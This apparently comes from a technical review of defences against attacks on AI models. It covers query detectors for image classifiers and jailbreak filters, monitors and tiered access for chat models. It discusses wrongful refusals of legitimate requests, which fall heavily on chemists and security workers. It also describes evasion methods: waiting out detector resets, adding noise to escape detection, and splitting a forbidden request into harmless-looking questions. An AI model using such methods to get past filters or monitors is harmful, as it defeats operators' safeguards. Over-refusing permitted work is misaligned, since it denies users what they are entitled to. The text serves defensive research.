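| Largest budget so far | Restarts | Square | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch with cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 14.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 0.05 | 9 | 24.5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 0.07 | 15 | 31.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
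| 0.09 | 21 | 49.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

With 200 pictures, each percentage is uncertain by up to about seven points. In the Square column, AdvQDet blocked nearly all of the attack's queries, so the attack could have learned very little from the model. Most of its successes must have come from patterns that happened to fool the model within the first few tries. No detector of repeated queries can prevent these successes, because they need hardly any repetition.

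Escaping detection raised the attacker's success rate by about 15 points at the original budget (from 24.5% to 39.0%) and by 26.5 points at the largest. The other successes are better evidence of a weak model than of a weak detector. Adversarial training should reduce them by making the model more robust, but it would lower clean accuracy.

Random cropping roughly cancelled the advantage of DazzlePatch, probably because cropping often removes the parts of the picture that the attack varies. But when Ali and colleagues raised the limit from 700 to 5,000 queries and adjusted the attack, its success rate with cropping rose from 11% to 17% in a single run. An operator would also have to check how much cropping lowers accuracy on clean images.

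### How long the restarts would take

Each restart requires the detector's memory to be empty again. If the operator clears it once a day, nine restarts take nine days and 21 take three weeks. An attacker can work on many pictures during that time.

QPA resets every 24 hours. According to Ali and colleagues, its designers estimated that an attacker who waited for resets would need 333 days on average. But in the tests, Square succeeded on 67.5% of pictures after four restarts, or four days. After 14 restarts and with a budget of up to 0.09, it succeeded on 96%. The 333-day estimate depends on an attack needing many more answers than it gets between resets, and these attacks needed very few.

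Keeping queries longer would slow the attacker down. If AdvQDet's operator kept them for 30 days, 21 restarts would take about 21 months. A service with a million queries a day would then have to store about 29 GB and search 30 million lists, which would take about 80 milliseconds per query at the measured speed. A service with 100 million queries a day would need nearly 3 terabytes and about 8 seconds per query without a faster search. Longer storage would not protect the 21% of pictures in the test on which the attack succeeded in its first run, before any reset.

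### False alarms on traffic signs

A longer memory also gives honest queries more chances to match. In the tests by Ali and colleagues, AdvQDet's false positive rate varied enormously between types of traffic sign. They counted a false positive when a sign matched a stored picture of a different sign. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, the one AdvQDet's designers used for traffic signs, the rates were:

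| Sign | False positive rate | Pictures tested |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.5% | 200 |
| Turn right ahead | 6.7% | 200 |
| Pedestrian | 13.3% | 60 |
| Speed limit 30 | 31.8% | 200 |
| Speed limit 20 | 33.3% | 60 |
| Bump ahead | 40.0% | 120 |
| Speed limit 80 | 72.6% | 200 |

Speed-limit signs share a shape, a border and most of their colours, so their encodings are more similar to each other than the stop sign's is to anything else. In theory, too, the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms gets worse as natural pictures get closer together. Because AdvQDet answers with the stored label, a driver-assistance system that sent a picture of an 80 sign could receive the speed limit from another sign.

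Raising AdvQDet's threshold would reduce false positives but make it easier for attackers to escape detection. An operator whose customers send a narrow range of pictures, such as traffic signs, X-rays or product photographs, should therefore measure false positives for each class before considering it.

### Checking whether the scores follow a trend

In June 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed a different way to reduce false alarms. Their detector first looks for groups of similar queries, using wider bins than Blacklight and some hidden randomness. This catches more attacks but also flags more honest customers. A second check then examines the model's scores for each group in the order the queries arrived.

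An attack chooses each query based on earlier answers, so its scores should tend to follow a trend. A camera's frames may be just as similar to one another, but their scores should go up and down without a pattern. The operator can check for a trend even if customers see only labels.

To detect a trend, Lee and colleagues use the Ljung–Box test, which calculates

Q = n(n + 2) × [ r₁² / (n − 1) + r₂² / (n − 2) + … ]

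Here n is the number of scores, r₁ is the correlation between each score and the one before it, r₂ is the correlation with the score two places back, and so on. Suppose a group has 15 queries and the test uses only r₁. A correlation of 0.7 gives a Q of 8.9, which random scores would reach about 0.3% of the time. A correlation of 0.2 gives a Q of 0.7, which random scores would reach about 39% of the time. The detector flags a group if this probability is below 2.5%.

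Lee and colleagues tested their detector and Blacklight on 100 sequences from five attacks and 300 harmless ones: 100 of random pictures, 100 of noisy copies of a single picture, and 100 of successive camera stills. Both detectors flagged all the attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Lee and colleagues' detector flagged none of the harmless sequences, while Blacklight flagged all 100 camera sequences with the CIFAR-10 model and 96 with the ImageNet model.

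This is a promising answer to the camera problem, but a busy service would be a harder test. Real scenes do have trends, such as when it gets dark or someone walks past. Even if the scores were random, the test would flag 2.5% of groups by chance. A camera that sends one frame a second produces 5,760 groups of 15 a day, so that rate would mean 144 false alarms. The clean result suggests that the real rate may be lower, but even 0.5% would mean 29 a day from one camera.

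The detector takes only about 2 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 query and 5 per ImageNet query on one processor core. It saves memory by keeping a limited number of groups, at most 51 in the tests, and dropping those that have gone longest without a new query. On a service with thousands of cameras, groups of harmless queries could push out an attack's group before it reached the second check. Detection took an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, so the shortest attacks could finish before being detected.

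Lee and colleagues tested the first check against OARS on 20 pictures from each dataset. The attacker needed noise of about 8 levels to escape the check, roughly twice as much as for Blacklight, and never succeeded within 50,000 queries. But their version of OARS also never beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reached success rates of 82% and 98% with the same two attacks, so its failure on that dataset is weak evidence that the first check works. The ImageNet result is more useful because the same attacks beat Blacklight on 35% and 55% of pictures there.

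They did not run an adaptive attack against the second check. An attacker who knows the operator is looking for trends has a reason to hide them, and can choose both the content and the order of the queries. Until an operator has tested the detector against such an attacker, the second check is better used to clear honest cameras of suspicion than to justify relaxing the first check.

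## Chat models: safety filters, wrongful refusals and access checks

The detectors in the previous two sections protect models that choose a label. A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, writes text, and attackers usually want it to write something its operator has forbidden, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. An input that gets such an answer is called a jailbreak. The attacker still has only an ordinary user's access, but several of the measures used so far have no clear equivalent for text.

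### No budget and no correct label

Image attacks need a perturbation budget, a limit on how much the attacker may change the picture, because too large a change could also change the right answer. The operator of a chat model wants certain content never to appear, whatever the user sends, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers therefore almost always let attackers send any input.

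For a jailbreak, the closest thing to an attack budget is the damage it does to the model's answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Because the damage varies so much, they expect attackers can find jailbreaks that do less damage.

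Success is also harder to define than for a classifier, whose label is either right or wrong. A chat model can answer a question well in many ways, and deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement. Researchers usually use another language model to decide this. Rando and colleagues list several problems with such judges. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing dangerous. An attack may also cause the judge to misclassify the answer. And a defence that blocks exactly what the judge labels harmful gets a perfect score, even if both miss the same attacks.

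Anyone can rerun an optimised attack on an image classifier, but tests of chat models are harder to repeat. People still find stronger attacks on chat models than programs do, so a test result depends on who took part, how long they tried and what they could earn. Companies also often update hosted models without saying so, which may prevent other researchers from repeating the test.

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be the easier problem, because the defender only has to prevent certain outputs. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms. The operator also has to keep answering ordinary users, and a defence can harm them most by wrongly refusing their requests.

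### What replaces clean accuracy

A chat model that refuses every request is safe but useless. Measuring clean accuracy exposes this kind of defence in a classifier, but no fixed set of labelled inputs covers everything people use a chat model for. An operator can instead measure four downsides of a defence.

| Cost | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | Share of legitimate requests refused, overall and by subject |
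| Lost ability | Scores on legitimate tasks with and without the defence |
| Delay | Time until the first word and until the complete answer |
| Computing | Added cost per exchange, compared with the model's own |

The refusal rate on live traffic includes some correct refusals, so it is only an upper limit on a filter's wrongful refusal rate unless reviewers check each refused request.

### How Anthropic trains its filters

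One common defence is a filter, a separate classifier that reads what the user sends, what the model writes, or both. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the filters that Anthropic built for its Claude models. They made the training data from a "constitution", which here means a list of forbidden and permitted topics in plain language:

1. The developers write the list. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry.
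2. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers on both kinds of topic.
3. Other programs translate and reword these examples or combine them with known jailbreaks.
4. The developers train one language model to classify inputs and another to classify outputs.

Adding training examples based on the permitted topics improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without refusing more of it.

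The output classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) whether the complete answer will be harmful. If its score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can therefore start reading without waiting for a check of the whole text, but they may see something harmful before the system stops. In a test with 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, this happened 117 times.

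### Human tests of the 2025 system

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. About 183 actively took part. They had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all questions in a subject. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail of an answer from a model without safeguards.

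The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports.

They use a simple model to show why partial answers may be of limited use. Suppose a weapon takes N steps, and an attacker completes each with 95% probability given a full answer and 50% given half the detail. If the filters allow full answers 60% of the time and half answers otherwise, the chance of completing a step falls to

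0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

The chance of completing every step falls from 7.7% to about 0.0002% for a 50-step task, but only from 77% to 27% for a five-step task. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't ask again after a failure, so it probably overstates the protection.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no commercial service could accept. The much lower refusal rates in the same paper belong to later systems, which had different tests:

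| System | Ordinary traffic refused | Test of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% | Attacks by the 183 active participants |
| Improved version for the same subjects | About 1.74% | A sample of the participants' earlier attacks |
| Version for chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without filters | Automated jailbreaks |

The filters in the last row reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. But nobody in the bounty programme attacked the second or third system directly, and earlier sections showed that a defence can look much better before someone designs an attack against it.

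### Who gets refused

The increase of 0.38 points was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 of them. As with image detectors, the effect differs greatly between users. In a test by Sharma and colleagues on 1,000 everyday conversations about chemistry, the chemical-weapons filters blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the average increase. The filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

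The last figure makes the model much less useful to a working chemist. If a model could answer 60% of such questions correctly and the filter blocked right and wrong answers equally often, the chemist would receive correct answers to only 44%. Larger classifiers caused fewer wrongful refusals at the same level of robustness but cost more to run.

Sharma and colleagues estimated from token prices that the chemical-weapons filters added 23.7% to computing costs. Conversations averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so most of the extra cost came from running the input through a second, smaller model.

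### The 2026 successor

Testers later found ways past the 2025 design, and experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of its successor. The newer filters check each answer together with the conversation, because an answer can look harmless without the question. They caught more attacks but used 50% more compute than the old pair of filters.

Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation needed by using a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes many internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. In one example, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. The operator of a hosted model already has the activations, but an outside user can't run such a probe because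 they don't have access to them.

Training the probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful answer can begin with a harmless greeting. The training therefore gives the error at token t the weight

exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z / τ)

Here z_t is the average score over the last 16 tokens, positive if the probe classifies them as harmful, and the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. τ was 1. If an exchange had only two positions, with scores of −3 for the greeting and 3 for the dangerous part, the greeting would get 0.25% of the weight, so the probe can learn to classify it as harmless. Averaging over 16 tokens also keeps one unusual word from stopping an answer.

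The finished system runs the probe on every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The final decision uses both the probe's score and the classifier's. The table compares four systems. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost (old filters = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Live traffic refused |
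|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the last system, and none found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. Its refusal rate was measured on a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, where a filter normally scores exchanges without blocking them. Unlike the 2025 paper, this one reports both a low refusal rate and extensive human testing for the same system.

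The drop in refusals and the gain in robustness are both less certain than they look. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.050% refusal rate with the 0.38 points from 2025, but in their own measurements the old design's refusal rate was only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The evidence for greater robustness is also weak, because it rests on testers finding only one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries. At the old filters' rate, they would have found 3.7 on average. If discoveries were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

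The fall in cost is much clearer. The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the old filters' cost, not the model's. If the old filters added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as the chemical-weapons version did, the new ones add less than 1%. But the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists may still get a disproportionate share of the refusals.

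All these figures come from Anthropic. The research organisation FAR.AI and government institutes in Britain and the United States also attacked versions of the newer system, but the table covers only Anthropic's own programme. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because Sharma and colleagues left out some details to keep the system secure. Rando and colleagues accept that layered, partly secret defences have protected users, but warn that secrecy can also prevent researchers from finding weaknesses.

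### Detection across conversations

Query comparison relies on an attack's queries being near-copies of one another, but someone trying to jailbreak a chat model doesn't have to keep most of an original text unchanged.

Similar wording is a weak sign of a shared purpose. "My tap drips, what should I do?" and "How can I fix a leaking faucet?" mean nearly the same thing but share only the word "I". "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" differ by one word, but the first is about software and the second about a snake. Honest inputs can also be almost identical, such as when a company's app puts the same long instructions before every customer's question.

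Comparing questions by meaning would match the two about the tap, but it would also match questions from a hundred students with the same homework. It could still miss an attacker who splits a forbidden request into questions that look harmless individually, a possibility Rando and colleagues mention. Those questions may differ in both wording and meaning, so a detector has to identify the request they add up to.

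OpenAI combines warning signs from different conversations instead of looking for near-copies, a safeguard that its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls "safety context". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's protections against cyberattacks use such context more than before. If OpenAI considers an account higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of requests and the monitoring covers more context. *Path to Astra* gives no false positive rate for these measures.

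Small error rates add up when a system remembers its suspicions. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of exchanges at random. Someone who has 20 exchanges a day reaches 1,000 in 50 days, and the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ = 39%

If a single flag made an account high risk, the operator would soon mistrust many of its most regular customers. False flags fall unevenly across users, so chemists and security researchers would probably be flagged sooner than other people. Because attackers are rare, most flagged accounts could belong to honest users.

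An attacker can also escape a bad record by opening a new account, unless the operator links the two.

### Giving vetted users more

The danger of some requests depends on who makes them. A proof-of-concept exploit is a working demonstration of how to break into a system through a security flaw. Defenders use it to check whether a flaw is real, but an intruder can use it to break in. No filter can reliably distinguish defenders from intruders by the request alone, so an operator can refuse such requests in the public version of the model and allow them for users whose identity and work it has checked.

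OpenAI does this with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. It was the first model the company judged to have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the public version reviews code and fixes flaws but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features at first.

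OpenAI's access programme, Daybreak, has two levels above the standard one. OpenAI described them as follows on a later help page:

| Level | Who can use it | Effect on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals |

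Some other models refuse less at the Blue level. An approved customer must also turn on the reduced refusals for each request and may not pass them on to its own customers.

An operator can turn off a safety filter for one customer, but changing what a model has learned to refuse may take another round of training. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that OpenAI's safety filters can block legitimate defensive work, so Blue access removed them for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model still refused some requests because of its training, and OpenAI trained a separate version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less.

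Opening more standard accounts doesn't help an attacker, because the public version has the same rules for all of them. The attacker has to jailbreak the public version or get into an approved organisation's account. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can retry, so the system card also includes a stricter test that counts the model as safe only if it withstands all of a set number of attempts. The public safeguards need to pass such tests, since approval for Red reduces refusals on the same model that everyone else uses.

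### Who bears the cost

Much of the burden falls on honest security workers without approval. Individuals can't apply for Red, so an independent researcher with Blue approval still gets the standard Astra. For individuals, OpenAI lists identity verification and hardware security keys (small devices that confirm a login) among the things to check. Approval isn't automatic, and a company can't get it by signing a contract.

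Access is easier for government bodies in the United States, because OpenAI promised to approve every verified one for Blue at half the commercial price. A company without approval can hire a company that has it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes partners that use the restricted models on a customer's behalf without giving the customer direct access. The customer can still get its systems tested, but depends on the partner's schedule and prices.

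The safeguards can also affect people whose work has no obvious connection with security. OpenAI warned that they might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long ones that a model carries out on its own. If Astra's monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In software that uses the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops and the developer has to handle the failure. OpenAI runs this monitor at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost", and may pass some of that cost on to customers in its prices.
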